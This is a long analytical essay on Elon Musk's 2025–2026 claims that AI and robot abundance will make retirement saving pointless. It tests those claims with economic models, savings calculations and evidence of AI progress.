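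Musk told Baron he thought a humanoid robot could be five times as productive as a person because it works faster and needs no holidays, meals or toilet breaks, IT Home reports. He estimated that 20 to 30 million of them could match the output of everyone now working in the United States. At five people per robot, that is the work of 100 to 150 million people. He had used the same ratio in September at a G20 meeting of innovation ministers, where he predicted more than a billion humanoid robots in less than a decade, according to money.ro's *Musk*.

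His figure for software was much smaller. He expected digital superintelligence to double the productivity of white-collar workers and so make the world economy 20% to 30% larger. He had given Isaacson the same range, or about $30 trillion, for AI that works only with text.

An economy that is 30% larger would be a huge achievement, but it would fall far short of abundance. In March, Musk had predicted that the economy would grow more than tenfold in ten years, an increase of at least 900%. By his own figures, nearly all of that growth has to come from robots, which he has said will be slow to manufacture at first. In the October post he mentioned only superintelligence. If the software is ready on time and the robots are 15 years late, people who retire in between will still need their savings.

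Much of the hour was about where to put the computers. Musk joked that "the pitchfork level for data centers is pretty high", meaning that local people are angry about them, and argued for building them in space, where there is constant sunlight. He guessed that SpaceX would launch the first of its Starmind computers, designed with the chipmaker Nvidia, in the third quarter of 2027 and very large numbers of them in 2029. Rogers reports these dates, which apply only to the computers. IBTimes UK notes that Musk gave no timetable with the remarks it quotes about castles, incomes and medical care.

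Musk also defended the data centres that SpaceX runs on the ground in Memphis, Tennessee. He said that restaurants there were busy and hotels were full, that SpaceX sometimes paid local workers twice what they had earned before, and that the city and county were collecting a lot of tax. These are sensible arguments for a data centre in 2026, when people in Memphis still need wages and local governments still need taxes. Musk did not tell Baron how residents or local governments would get by as paid work disappeared.

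Neither Rogers nor IT Home reports that Musk said anything to Baron about retirement saving. IT Home mentions his advice not to save only as background, among several earlier predictions that many people doubted. Press accounts cover only part of the hour-long interview, so he may have raised the subject. His comments about income are relevant to retirement saving, but these accounts don't report him saying who would pay the income or when it would start.

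Baron was unlikely to press Musk on this. IT Home describes him as one of Musk's largest shareholders and firmest supporters. When he introduced Musk at the 2025 conference, Baron said that nobody had changed "our lives" more, especially financially. He has made a lot of money by believing Musk when others did not, which is a point in favour of Musk's record with cars and rockets. As a shareholder, he also gains if other investors believe the forecast. Rogers notes that Baron did not ask about Tesla's announcement that week that it would wind down production of its Cybertruck pickup.

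### What stayed constant and what moved

Of the statements in the table, only those from December, January and 29 October are about saving itself.

| Date | Setting | Claim | Horizon | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2025 | Reply on X | No poverty, so no need to save | "In the future" | None |
| 6 January 2026 | *Moonshots* podcast | Saving for retirement won't matter | 10 or 20 years | His other predictions come true |
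| March | Abundance Summit | Money stops being relevant | "Some point in the future" | None for money |
| 17 April | Post on X | Federal cheques give people a high income | None | Output outgrows the money supply |
| 23 July | *The Economist* | Money won't matter | 2036 | No catastrophe such as nuclear war |
| September | G20 innovation meeting | A billion robots, each doing the work of five people | Under ten years | None reported |
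| 29 September | White House | Abundance and a universal high income | None | "Likeliest" result, not certain |
| 20 October | *The Builders* podcast | Currency survives but stops mattering | None | Output outgrows what the Earth's surface allows |
| 29 October | Reply on X | Saving for the distant future is pointless | "Distant future" | None |
| 6 November | Baron conference | Extremely high income for all; today's money looks like seashells | None reported | None reported |

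Musk's reasoning hardly changed in these eleven months. He argued that machines will make more than people want, that everyone will share in it, and that private savings will therefore be useless. He described the universal income he expects in stronger terms over time, but has not said how much it would be. He called it "high" in December 2025 and "extremely high" in November 2026. Money.pl's *Elon Musk o "epickim dochodzie" i przyszłości AI. Co planuje?* (2026) reported in December 2026 that he was predicting a universal "epic" income within a decade.

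Musk's timeline for when retirement savings would become unnecessary changed repeatedly. He gave a range in January, no date in March, a single year in July and no date again in October. His forecast for superintelligence barely changed, so it does not explain the differences.

His certainty also varied, and seems to depend mostly on how much time or space he had. He usually mentioned something that could go wrong in long interviews, but did not in either of his short replies on X about saving. His confidence had not been growing before the October post. A month earlier he had told reporters that abundance was only the most likely outcome, and Fore had reported him as saying that money might "not even matter", which is weaker than his flat prediction in July.

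The January podcast is therefore a better guide to Musk's views on retirement saving than the post that made the headlines. On the podcast, he gave a time horizon and a condition, and he has not withdrawn either.

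## The economic argument from cheap goods to irrelevant money

Musk has not set out his reasoning about saving from start to finish in any one place. His interviews and posts together give an argument with eight steps:

1. AI and robots take over nearly all the work that people do now.
2. Output grows much faster than the amount of money.
3. Prices fall.
4. The government issues money to everyone.
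5. The payments are large and dependable enough to support people who own nothing.
6. Machines can make more of whatever people want to buy.
7. Everyone has what they want.
8. Nobody has a reason to save.

Musk states most of these steps himself but leaves out two. He calls the income high but has not argued that governments would keep paying it for the 20 or 30 years of a retirement. He also has not said that machines can make more of everything, and when Ron Baron pressed him on this in November 2025, he allowed an exception. Both missing steps are weaker than the part about money and prices.

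### Money, prices and output

Musk's claims about prices rest on an identity that economists call the equation of exchange:

M × V = P × Q

In the equation MV = PQ, M is the amount of money, and V is its velocity, the number of times a year that people spend the average dollar on new goods and services. P is the average price, and Q is the quantity of output. The two sides are equal by definition, because what buyers spend is what sellers receive. Using the equation to make a forecast requires an assumption about V, usually that it stays constant.

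Suppose output grows about 26% a year, as in Musk's March forecast of a tenfold economy, while the money supply grows 5% a year and V does not change. Prices would then fall about 17% a year (1.05 ÷ 1.26 ≈ 0.83). To keep prices stable, the money supply would also have to grow about 26% a year.

| Output after ten years | Money growth per year | Price change per year | Cost of today's $100 basket after ten years |
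|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times today's | 0% | −21% | $10 |
| Ten times today's | 5% | −17% | $16 |
| Ten times today's | 26% | None | $100 |
| Ten times today's | 40% | +11% | $289 |
| 30% above today's | 5% | +2% | $125 |

In July Minton Beddoes raised the usual objection with Musk, that a government causes inflation when it creates money without new revenue. Musk replied that there is no inflation if production rises dramatically and the money supply grows more slowly, according to Il Foglio (2026). He had made the same argument for federal cheques in April. He is right if output does grow tenfold. On *Moonshots* he went further and said the government would have to print money faster to prevent too much deflation, according to Stellar Moments' summary of the podcast, *Elon Musk on AGI, the Singularity* (2026).

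The bottom row of the table uses Musk's upper estimate of how much superintelligent software would add to the economy without robots. In that case, money growth of 5% a year produces ordinary inflation, and large federal cheques would raise inflation further.

The American Spectator's *When Billionaires Abolish Economics* criticises Musk for reducing prices to a simple ratio of goods to money. One omission is timing. A government can send cheques within weeks, but robot factories take years to build, so cheques that would be harmless in 2036 could cause severe inflation in 2028.

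The ratio also leaves out how people react. If prices fell 17% a year, people would have good reason to hold cash and delay purchases. V would drop, and prices would fall even faster. But if people believed that money would be useless by 2036, they would hurry to spend it while shops still took it, and prices would rise. Musk predicts both deflation and the end of money, but the two expectations would have opposite effects on spending.

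The equation also implies a limit on how much a government can hand out by creating money without raising prices. Suppose people spend the average dollar 1.4 times a year, which is close to the recent US figure for a broad measure of money. If output grows 26% a year and the government, rather than the banks, creates all the new money, it can create money worth about 18% of a year's output without raising prices. That would be a modest income today. In an economy ten times as large, it would be about 1.8 times today's average output per person, which most people would call a high income. But if output stopped growing, the government could not create any money without causing inflation, and the payments would have to come from taxes or borrowing.

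### What falling prices do to savings

Deflation makes saved cash more valuable. If prices fell 17% a year for ten years, $10,000 in cash would buy what about $61,000 buys today, a return few investments have matched. The worker in the earlier example, who saves $11,620 a year, could keep one year's savings in cash and use it in 2036 to buy goods that cost about $71,000 today.

Falling prices therefore cannot make savings worthless, but they can make them unnecessary. The worker's desired retirement spending of about $48,400 a year would fall to only about $7,900 at 2036 prices. The law does not cut Social Security benefits when prices fall. After about four years of such deflation, a retiree who already received $25,140 a year in benefits could afford the same standard of living without any savings.

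This is a better argument for Musk's conclusion than any he has given, but it depends on Social Security continuing to pay benefits when few people earn the wages that fund it. An 84% fall in prices would greatly help someone with a fixed income, but someone with no income or savings still couldn't buy anything. Whether people can stop saving depends mainly on who receives income once machines do the work.

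### Wages when machines can do everything

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers. The rest goes to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and software. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) presents a mathematical model of what happens to wages as machines take over more tasks. The model starts with a labour share of 66%.

In the model, producing anything requires many small tasks, some of which take a machine more computing power than others. As computing improves, machines can do harder tasks, but some still require people. Those tasks limit total production, so the people who do them earn good wages. As machines take over more tasks, workers compete for the few that are left. Eventually there are more than enough workers for those tasks, and a worker earns no more than it would cost to have a machine do the same job.

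| Scenario | How fast machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise nearly as fast as output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks at once, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

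In both scenarios with full automation, output eventually grows 18% a year while wages stay flat, so the labour share halves about every four years. With the values Korinek and Suh chose, wages settle at about 36% of their starting level, so the worker who earns $60,000 would earn about $21,400. Cheaper goods would not offset this fall, because the model already measures wages by the goods they buy.

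Wages collapse so completely in the model partly because it assumes that machines are equally good at every task they can do. If robots were a hundred times better than people at engineering but only twice as good at gardening, it would make economic sense to leave some gardening to people, and wages could rise even as the labour share fell. The economist Philip Trammell makes this point in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He notes that Italians collectively earn less than the rest of the world, but each of them earns more than they would if Italy were the only country. He also thinks wages could fall to zero.

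An earlier essay by Trammell and Patel, *Capital in the 22nd Century*, considers who would own the machines. They argue that capital accumulation has so far been self-correcting. When there aren't enough workers to use every hammer, an extra hammer is worth less and each worker's labor is worth more, so wages rise. Capital's share of income in rich countries has mostly stayed between 20% and 40%. Robots that need no workers would end this correction, and the share of income going to their owners would approach 100%.

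Ownership is very unequal. Trammell and Patel report that in 2023 the wealthiest 1% of US households held 54% of the publicly traded shares owned by households, while the poorer half held 1%. About half of the poorer group's wealth is in property, usually their own homes, and a cheap house does not help produce robots. Without redistribution, most people would therefore get very little of the new income.

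Trammell and Patel reach nearly the opposite conclusion to Musk's about retirement. Young people now invest part of their wages and live on the proceeds when they are old. Without wages, they would have nothing to invest, so retirement saving would end because people could no longer afford it. They advise people who are not among the very richest to start accumulating capital as early as possible. Their advice is for readers who care about their share of future wealth, though, and someone who only wants to live comfortably may not need it.

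Brian Albrecht, an economist, replied in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that the labour share could fall a long way without approaching zero. Capital's share can reach 100% only if people have no advantage left in any task or capital keeps growing without limit. Capital can keep growing only if new machines always earn more than the cost of replacing old ones and rewarding savers for waiting. Albrecht thinks rapid progress could make AI hardware lose 30% of its value a year, because each new model makes the last one obsolete. Capital's share might then settle at 70% or 80%.

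His point also weakens the growth forecast. Korinek and Suh assume that capital loses 10% of its value a year. If it loses 30%, growth under full automation in their model falls from 18% a year to 8%, and the economy takes nearly 30 years to grow tenfold instead of 13 or 14. Even 18% a year is slower than Musk's forecast for the next ten years.

Other replies question the essay's assumptions about society. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson doubts that property law would stay the same if AI could do everything, according to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*. He also points out that people found new kinds of valued work after machines replaced most farm labour. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, adds that Trammell and Patel assume, without saying so, that the world will go on supporting human life. If property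 law did break down, neither a retirement account nor a legal right to a universal high income would be of much use.

People might also keep earning money because customers want some things done by a human. A concert by people, for example, differs from one by robots, however well the robots play. Trammell shows that even a mild preference for human work could keep the labour share high, because people would stay scarce as machines multiplied. He doubts that it will, partly because human performers would have to compete for customers' time with entertainment that was better in every other way. Arts, entertainment and recreation now make up 1.1% of the US economy, and wages in the sector make up less than 0.6%.

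### Who gets Ron Baron's house

At his November 2025 conference, Baron asked Musk how people would decide who gets what in an age of abundance, and whether somebody who wanted to buy his house could "just come in and start living there."

Musk replied that robots would build anyone a house, even a castle, "as long as you don't insist on it being in a particular location", according to The Singju Post. He had joked earlier in the talk that the country is so empty that someone flying across it who tried to hit a person with a water balloon would miss. The United States has room for many more houses, but most of that room is far from where people most want to live.

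Baron's house is a positional good, one whose supply cannot grow with output. Suppose 100 houses overlook a bay and 1,000 households want one. If every household's income rises tenfold, the same 100 households can still outbid the others, and the houses cost about ten times as much. If everyone receives the same high income and nobody works, the houses go to people who have other wealth, such as shares, an inheritance or savings.

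Cash would be a poor way to save for such a house. In the example where money grows 5% a year, $10,000 in cash buys six times as many ordinary goods after ten years, but average incomes in dollars rise by 63%. If the price of houses on the bay rises as fast as incomes, the share of the price that $10,000 covers falls by 39%. Shares in the companies that own the robots would probably keep up with house prices better than cash.

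Michael Saylor, the founder of the software company Strategy, made a similar objection in August. "Everybody doesn't get a Hampton's house," he said, according to Fortune (2026), referring to the expensive beach towns near New York. He also said technology has already made many luxuries of kings common. The Daily Economy's *Even Elon’s Techno-Utopia Won’t Make Money Meaningless* argues that exclusive schools and political influence would also stay scarce, and that people spend more of their income on such things as they get richer. Money would still be needed to decide who gets them.

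Musk's argument is stronger for medical care. He told Baron that money alone can't give everyone a great surgeon because there are so few of them, and that factories will be able to build robot surgeons. If the robots work, they could end that shortage and eliminate one of the largest expenses of old age.

Food, heating, medical care and help around the house matter more to most retirees than a home in the Hamptons, and machines could in principle supply all four. Retirees who already own a home where they want to live are largely safe from competition over location, but a renter who wants to stay near grandchildren in an expensive city would still have a reason to save after nearly everything else had become cheap.

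### A small share of a very large economy

The best argument for Musk is that if output grew enough, a small share of it could support everyone, even if prices stayed above zero. The United States now produces roughly $90,000 worth of goods and services per person a year. If that grew tenfold to $900,000, the $48,400 a year that the worker hopes to live on after 40 years of saving would be only 5.4% of output per person. The owners of the machines could keep more than 94% of output, and the rest would still give each person, including children, that much to live on.

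Even a narrow tax base might almost be enough. Trammell and Patel put the share of income that goes to the owners of natural resources at about 5% worldwide. In the tenfold US economy, the same share would be $45,000 per person. At a thousand times today's output, which Musk thinks would satisfy every want people can think of, the worker's standard would be about 0.05% of output. Musk has also spoken of an economy close to a million times today's, in which "literally any need you possibly want can be met" (quoted by gentic.news).

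A collapse in the labour share therefore need not make anyone poor. At that level of output, a society could support everyone in comfort while remaining far more unequal than any society today. But this would require transfers, which growth alone does not ensure. In a 2024 essay that Lichtenberg describes, Khosla warned that falling wages, lost jobs and deflation could just as easily deepen inequality. Trammell and Patel think redistribution could become easier because governments would no longer need to reward hard work, but harder because owners could move robot factories to countries with lower taxes.

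### The Economist's objections

In *Should you be afraid of Elon Musk?* (2026), an editorial published with its July interview, The Economist accepts that an infinite supply of everything would make everything free, so people would have nothing to save for and no use for money. But it calls such a supply "almost inconceivable", because Manhattan penthouses, raw materials and energy are limited, and there is only one *Mona Lisa*.

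This refutes the claim that money will disappear, but it is a weaker objection to the claim that retirement savings will become unnecessary. Few people save for old age to buy a penthouse or the *Mona Lisa*, and they don't need an infinite supply of anything. A good can still have a price and be so cheap that nobody saves up for it, as with salt.

Limits on raw materials could be more serious, because they might stop the economy from becoming large enough. Korinek and Suh tested this by adding a fixed input, such as minerals, to their model and giving it 10% of income. Even in their business-as-usual scenario, where there is always work that only people can do, wages then peak after about ten years and growth eventually stops. But their model doesn't allow for new technology that could replace the scarce input, and Trammell and Patel expect natural resources to remain a small part of the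 economy for a long time.

The editorial's hardest question for Musk is how anyone would raise the enormous sums needed to build the AI and the robots if people no longer had a reason to save. In Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, growth of 18% a year requires people to save and reinvest 56% of output, roughly three times the share that the United States saves now.

Musk could answer that companies and their wealthy owners will do that saving, and that the economy will hardly need an ordinary worker's 401(k) contributions. He may be right, but the people who save will own the machines, and everyone else will depend on them or on a government for an income. According to the editorial, anyone who plans to hold SpaceX shares for the long term must believe both in Musk's vision of AI and in the usefulness of saving.

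## Whether a likely age of abundance makes saving pointless

Even if abundance is likely, people have to decide how much to save before they know whether it will arrive, and someone who finds out at 67 that it hasn't can't go back and save more. How likely would abundance have to be before it made sense to save less, or to stop?

### A model with two periods

In a simple model, a saver's working life and retirement are equally long. The saver earns 1 while working, puts aside a share s of it at no interest, and receives a public pension of b in retirement. With probability p, an age of abundance begins before retirement, and private savings then add nothing to anyone's life. Otherwise the saver lives on b + s.

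Assume too that well-being rises with the logarithm of spending, so that each doubling of spending adds the same amount. Economists often use this assumption because an extra $1,000 matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. If the saver cares equally about both periods, the best saving rate is the one that maximises

ln(1 − s) + (1 − p) × ln(b + s)

Life under abundance is equally good at any saving rate, so it drops out. The saver should go on saving until the well-being lost by giving up a little more now equals the expected gain later:

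1 ÷ (1 − s) = (1 − p) ÷ (b + s)

Rearranging gives the best saving rate, or zero if the result is negative:

s = ((1 − p) − b) ÷ (1 + (1 − p))

| Chance of abundance | Best saving rate with no pension | Best saving rate with a pension of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 40% |
| 50% | 33% | 20% |
| 80% | 17% | 0% |
| 90% | 9% | 0% |

The rates are high because savings in the model earn nothing and retirement lasts as long as the career. A real person's best savings rate also depends on health, debts, taxes and family, so the percentages illustrate the reasoning and are not a savings plan.

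Musk is right that a credible forecast of abundance justifies saving less. If the odds of abundance are even, the saver without a pension should save a third less, and the saver with a pension should save half as much. But saving nothing is best for the saver without a pension only if abundance is certain, and for the saver with a pension only if p, the probability of abundance, is at least 1 − b.

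Social Security gives the worker in the earlier example a fairly high income floor. Adjusted for a 40-year career and a 20-year retirement, the formula cuts the worker's saving from $11,620 a year to about $1,940 at a 50% chance of abundance, and to nothing once the chance passes 58%. If Congress let benefits fall to 78% of the scheduled amount, the worker would need to save about $4,160 a year at a 50% chance.

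*How much money should we be saving for retirement?* (Denkenberger, 2025) offers a simpler rule for people who expect AI to transform the world soon. They estimate the chance that this will not have happened by the time they retire, and save that percentage of what they would otherwise have saved. The rule gives the same result as the model for a saver with a pension of 0.2 at even odds, but it gives too low a figure for a saver without a pension. Denkenberger's early calculations also suggested saving somewhat more than the rule does, and the post makes exceptions for people who expect to lose their jobs soon and for those whose employers match contributions generously.

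### Caution matters as much as the forecast

The logarithm describes someone with a fairly mild fear of poverty. Economists measure this fear with a number, γ, which is 1 for the logarithm and higher for more cautious people. For other values of γ, (1 − p) in the formula is raised to the power 1/γ.

With this change, at γ = 4, a saver with a pension of 0.2 who thinks abundance is 90% likely should save 23% of earnings instead of nothing, and should stop saving only if the chance exceeds 99.8%. At even odds, the worker earning $60,000 should save about $8,910 a year instead of $1,940.

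Two people who agree completely about AI can therefore reasonably save very different amounts. If Musk's 80% chance of a great future meant an 80% chance of abundance before retirement, the saver with the pension would save nothing at γ = 1 and 28% at γ = 4.

The model also assumes, in Musk's favour, that extra money is useless under abundance. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) describes two cases in which people who expect rapid growth would have no reason to save less. New products might keep extra money valuable however rich people became, or people might care only about how they live compared with others. Savings would still help someone who wants a new treatment that adds ten years of life, or Ron Baron's house.

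### Catastrophe

Savings would also be useless if AI killed everyone. In the model, a chance of extinction has the same effect as a chance of abundance, so the saver adds the two. Someone with a pension of 0.2 who expects a 50% chance of abundance and a 20% chance of extinction should save about 8% of earnings, compared with 20% without the risk of extinction.

People seem to save less when they expect to die sooner. Chow and colleagues review studies of this, including one from Malawi, where a new AIDS therapy raised life expectancy and people responded by saving more and spending more on education. In another study, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which typically shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

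The fear of nuclear war is a closer parallel, because such a war threatened everyone at once. In *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (1990), the economist Joel Slemrod compared 20 mostly wealthy countries in the early 1980s. He found that a 10% increase in the share of people who thought a world war was likely went with a private saving rate 4.1 percentage points lower. That effect is so large that other differences between the countries may explain part of it.

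*Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) found the same pattern in telephone surveys of Americans from 1990. People who feared nuclear war more were less likely to be saving, even after allowing for many economic and psychological differences. An earlier study of US saving, *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (Slemrod, 1982), also found a large effect but did not treat it as conclusive. None of these studies can rule out that gloomy people fear war and also save little for some other reason.

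Some Americans saved less in 1983 because they expected a world war, but the war did not happen and many of them have since retired. Allison Schrager, in a Bloomberg column that Advisor Perspectives (2026) republished, accepts that Musk would be right about saving if AI killed everyone, but says the possibility should not dictate anyone's retirement strategy. The model supports a weaker conclusion, that a real chance of extinction is a reason to save somewhat less, but people should still plan mainly for the futures in which they are alive and need money.

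### Wages collapse and no payments arrive

The most worrying future for savers is one between abundance and extinction, in which machines push wages down and governments do not replace the lost income. Savings would be worth more to their owners in that future than in any other.

Even a small chance that the pension fails changes how much to save. At an 80% chance of abundance, the saver with a pension of 0.2 should save nothing if the pension is certain. The best saving rate rises to almost 6% if the pension fails in one-tenth of the cases without abundance, or 2% of all cases, because the saver would then have only savings to live on.

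Wages may also fall long before retirement. The Social Security Administration's *Retirement Implications of a Low Wage Growth, Low Real Interest Rate Economy* explains that, in the life-cycle theory, someone who learns that their lifetime income will be lower spends less from then on. A 35-year-old who expects to earn much less after 45 should therefore spend less now, even if goods later become cheaper.

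Varghese's *If AI makes us richer, can you afford to save less?* gives the example of a household in the United Arab Emirates. AI cuts its monthly bills by 100 dirhams, but one of its earners gets fewer shifts and takes home 400 dirhams less. The household has 300 dirhams less a month, even though prices have fallen as Musk predicted.

### Owning part of the machines

If most income comes from machines, people can replace lost wages by owning some of the machines. L Rudolf L's *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024) argues that AI that replaces workers makes capital more important and gives society less incentive to care about people. Value Research's *How to save for Musk's utopia* applies the same reasoning to ordinary savers and concludes that they can buy a small part of the robots by investing in shares every month. The columnist admits to running an investment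 advice business.

*Hedging the Singularity* (2026), by Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, uses a model to show how such insurance could work. Chen wrote the outline and had AI agents produce most of the paper. In the main example, a sudden advance in AI raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household has to cut its spending by 25%. AI companies' dividends more than triple, while other companies' dividends rise by only 20%, so AI shares pay out the most when the household most needs money.

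Buyers of AI shares may already be paying for this insurance, though. In Chen's model, if the chance of such an advance is 1% a year, AI shares cost 26.5 times their annual dividends, compared with 13.3 times for other shares. The gap narrows if the advance might cause extinction, because no insurance pays out after extinction.

The insurance is also incomplete. Much of the AI industry belongs to founders and private investors, and the proportion of US corporate capital in private companies rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%, according to Trammell and Patel. Some of these companies eventually sell shares to the public, as SpaceX did, but usually after much of their growth. Even a correct forecast of rapid growth might not raise share prices, because it would also raise interest rates, which would make distant profits worth less today. Chow and colleagues consider the overall effect on share prices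 ambiguous.

AI shares would not protect savers if AI disappoints. In one of Schrager's scenarios, AI is useful but does little for productivity at first, the data centres don't pay off, and the stock market falls and takes years to recover. People would still need their retirement savings, and those who had put everything into AI companies would have lost much of the money. A fund that owns the whole market protects less against displacement than AI shares do, but it is safer if AI falls short.

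Bank deposits and bonds carry a different risk because interest rates could fall. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, modelled an economy in which AI takes over most work and growth rises from 2% to 11% a year. In the model, safe interest rates fall to near zero, while the extra return on shares grows from 6% to more than 20%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Workers who can't invest in shares save more despite the low rates, which Maresca calls "a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power" (quoted in Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*).

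### If governments share the gains

Taxes and transfers could remove the advantage of owning AI shares for a household that could count on receiving the money. In a more extreme example from Chen, total consumption rises tenfold but the household's own spending halves. A 30% tax on the AI owners' consumption, paid out to the household, would leave it with 3.5 times its original spending, even if 27% of the money were wasted.

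Whether people should save more or less than they do now can depend on how the gains from AI are shared. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) compares two ways of dividing the income from AI labour. If every household gets an equal share, people who expect AI spend more before it arrives, and total saving is negative for the first 5 to 12 years. If shares are proportional to wealth, households compete to build up wealth, and the saving rate jumps to about 80%, a figure Maresca calls extreme. All households in the model start out equal, so none gets ahead by saving this much, but a household that saved less would fall behind.

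Musk's advice assumes something close to equal sharing. Governments could bring that about by taxing capital, but owners could respond by moving it abroad, and higher returns would let them do so faster. In an example from Trammell and Patel, an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. If the investor puts all new investment in the other country, that country will hold twice as much capital as the first after around a decade at a 5% return, or after a year at a 100% return.

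Small owners could also lose their capital without any violent seizure. *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how laws and financial systems could become so complex that most owners lose out through due process.

Owning shares as insurance still makes sense when redistribution is a prospect, because people would need the insurance only if redistribution failed. But that prospect reduces how much insurance is worth buying, and a legal guarantee of a high income would reduce it much further.

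### Being wrong at 30 and at 60

Value Research argues that people who keep saving will have lost "almost nothing" if Musk is right, while people who stop will be ruined if he is wrong. The comparison is broadly right, but it depends on the saver's age and on what counts as stopping.

Two people each earn $60,000 and plan to save $6,000 a year from age 30 to 67. Their savings earn 4% a year after inflation, so they can save less than the worker in the earlier example. Each would retire with about $490,000, enough for $36,100 a year over 20 years. Social Security would bring that to $61,200 a year.

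One of them is 30 in 2026 and has saved nothing yet. The other is 60 and has already built up about $336,500.

| | Aged 30 in 2026 | Aged 60 in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending given up by continuing to save | $60,000 by 2036 | $42,000 by retirement in 2033 |
| Retirement income after continuing | $61,200 a year | $61,200 a year |
| Retirement income after stopping | $45,900, if saving resumes in 2036 | $57,700, with existing savings left invested |

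The 30-year-old loses more by stopping because early deposits have longest to grow. The first ten deposits of $6,000 would grow to about $208,000 by age 67, or 42% of the final total. The 60-year-old's last seven deposits would grow to only $47,400.

Older savers can make a much worse mistake by spending what they already have. Suppose the 60-year-old keeps saving until 67 but then plans for the money to last only until 2046, the later of Musk's dates. The retiree can then spend $74,200 a year instead of $61,200. If abundance hasn't arrived by 2046, the retiree will be 80, with no savings and $25,140 a year to live on.

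Needless saving also has a cost. The sum of $60,000 is much more than "almost nothing", and the 30-year-old gives up a tenth of each year's pay at an age when many people are raising children or trying to buy a home.

The logarithmic measure of well-being allows a rough comparison of the two mistakes, assuming that abundance arrives by 2036 or not at all and that a year at 35 counts as much as a year at 75. If the 30-year-old stops saving for ten years and then resumes at $6,000 a year, the pause is worthwhile only if the chance of abundance is above 82%. If the saver makes up the whole shortfall by saving $10,400 a year from age 40, the threshold falls to 54%. More cautious people would need higher odds in both cases.

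The lower threshold is the best argument for young people who want to take Musk's advice, since it means they can stop saving for a while and later make up most of the shortfall. But making it up takes 27 years of steady wages. If AI has cut wages by 2036 without bringing abundance, they will lack both the savings and the income to replace them.

### What savers can undo later

People who save too much can usually adjust by retiring early, working fewer hours, giving money away or spending it, although withdrawing from a US retirement account before about 60 often means paying a tax penalty. They cannot get back the chance to spend the money when they were younger.

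People who save too little have fewer ways to correct the mistake than people who save too much, and some chances to save expire quickly. A worker who doesn't contribute in a given year normally loses that year's employer match. If the employer adds 50 cents to each dollar, the worker breaks even in expected dollars despite a one-in-three chance that AI will make the savings useless.

Someone who leaves a job at 60 in the hope of abundance may also be unable to return to work, especially if machines have taken over similar jobs by the time the money runs low. Trammell and Patel make the same point about capital. A family that squanders its fortune today can rebuild it from wages, but they write that recovery would be "essentially impossible" once wages have gone.

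Denkenberger notes that young people can revise their plans as they learn more. Varghese suggests they might look for a lasting fall in the cost of housing or care, or a new source of income dependable enough to put in a budget. A 30-year-old can wait years for such evidence and, if wages hold up, still raise or lower their savings rate in response, but a 60-year-old may not see it until after they stop working.

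## How far measured progress supports the forecast

Savers can already check parts of Musk's forecast against evidence. He expects very capable AI, then a huge number of robots, then rapid growth and falling prices. By early December 2026, AI had improved considerably, but Tesla had only just begun factory production of its robot, and there was little sign of the change he predicts in economic growth or the main costs of old age.

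### What AI can do

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on the proof and announced the next day that its steps were valid. OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing fluids, in September. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution on the same day as the Riemann proof.

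Alpöge, an expert, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which generations of experts had failed to do without AI. He guided the search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

AI also seems to be speeding up its own development. METR, a research group that tests AI models, sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026 to study this. They estimated that the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up.

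The size of the speed-up is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the scores are analysed. It is 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies. Outsiders can't check the main conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's claim covers only scores on well-specified tasks.

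Even so, this is some of the best evidence for Musk's timetable. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. If AI keeps making AI research faster, superintelligence could arrive earlier than past trends suggest. But METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

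### Why no test measures "all humans combined"

Musk's usual benchmark is AI that exceeds the intelligence of all humans combined, which has no agreed unit of measurement. Researchers can compare an AI with a person on a particular task, but nobody has a score for the combined intelligence of eight billion people.

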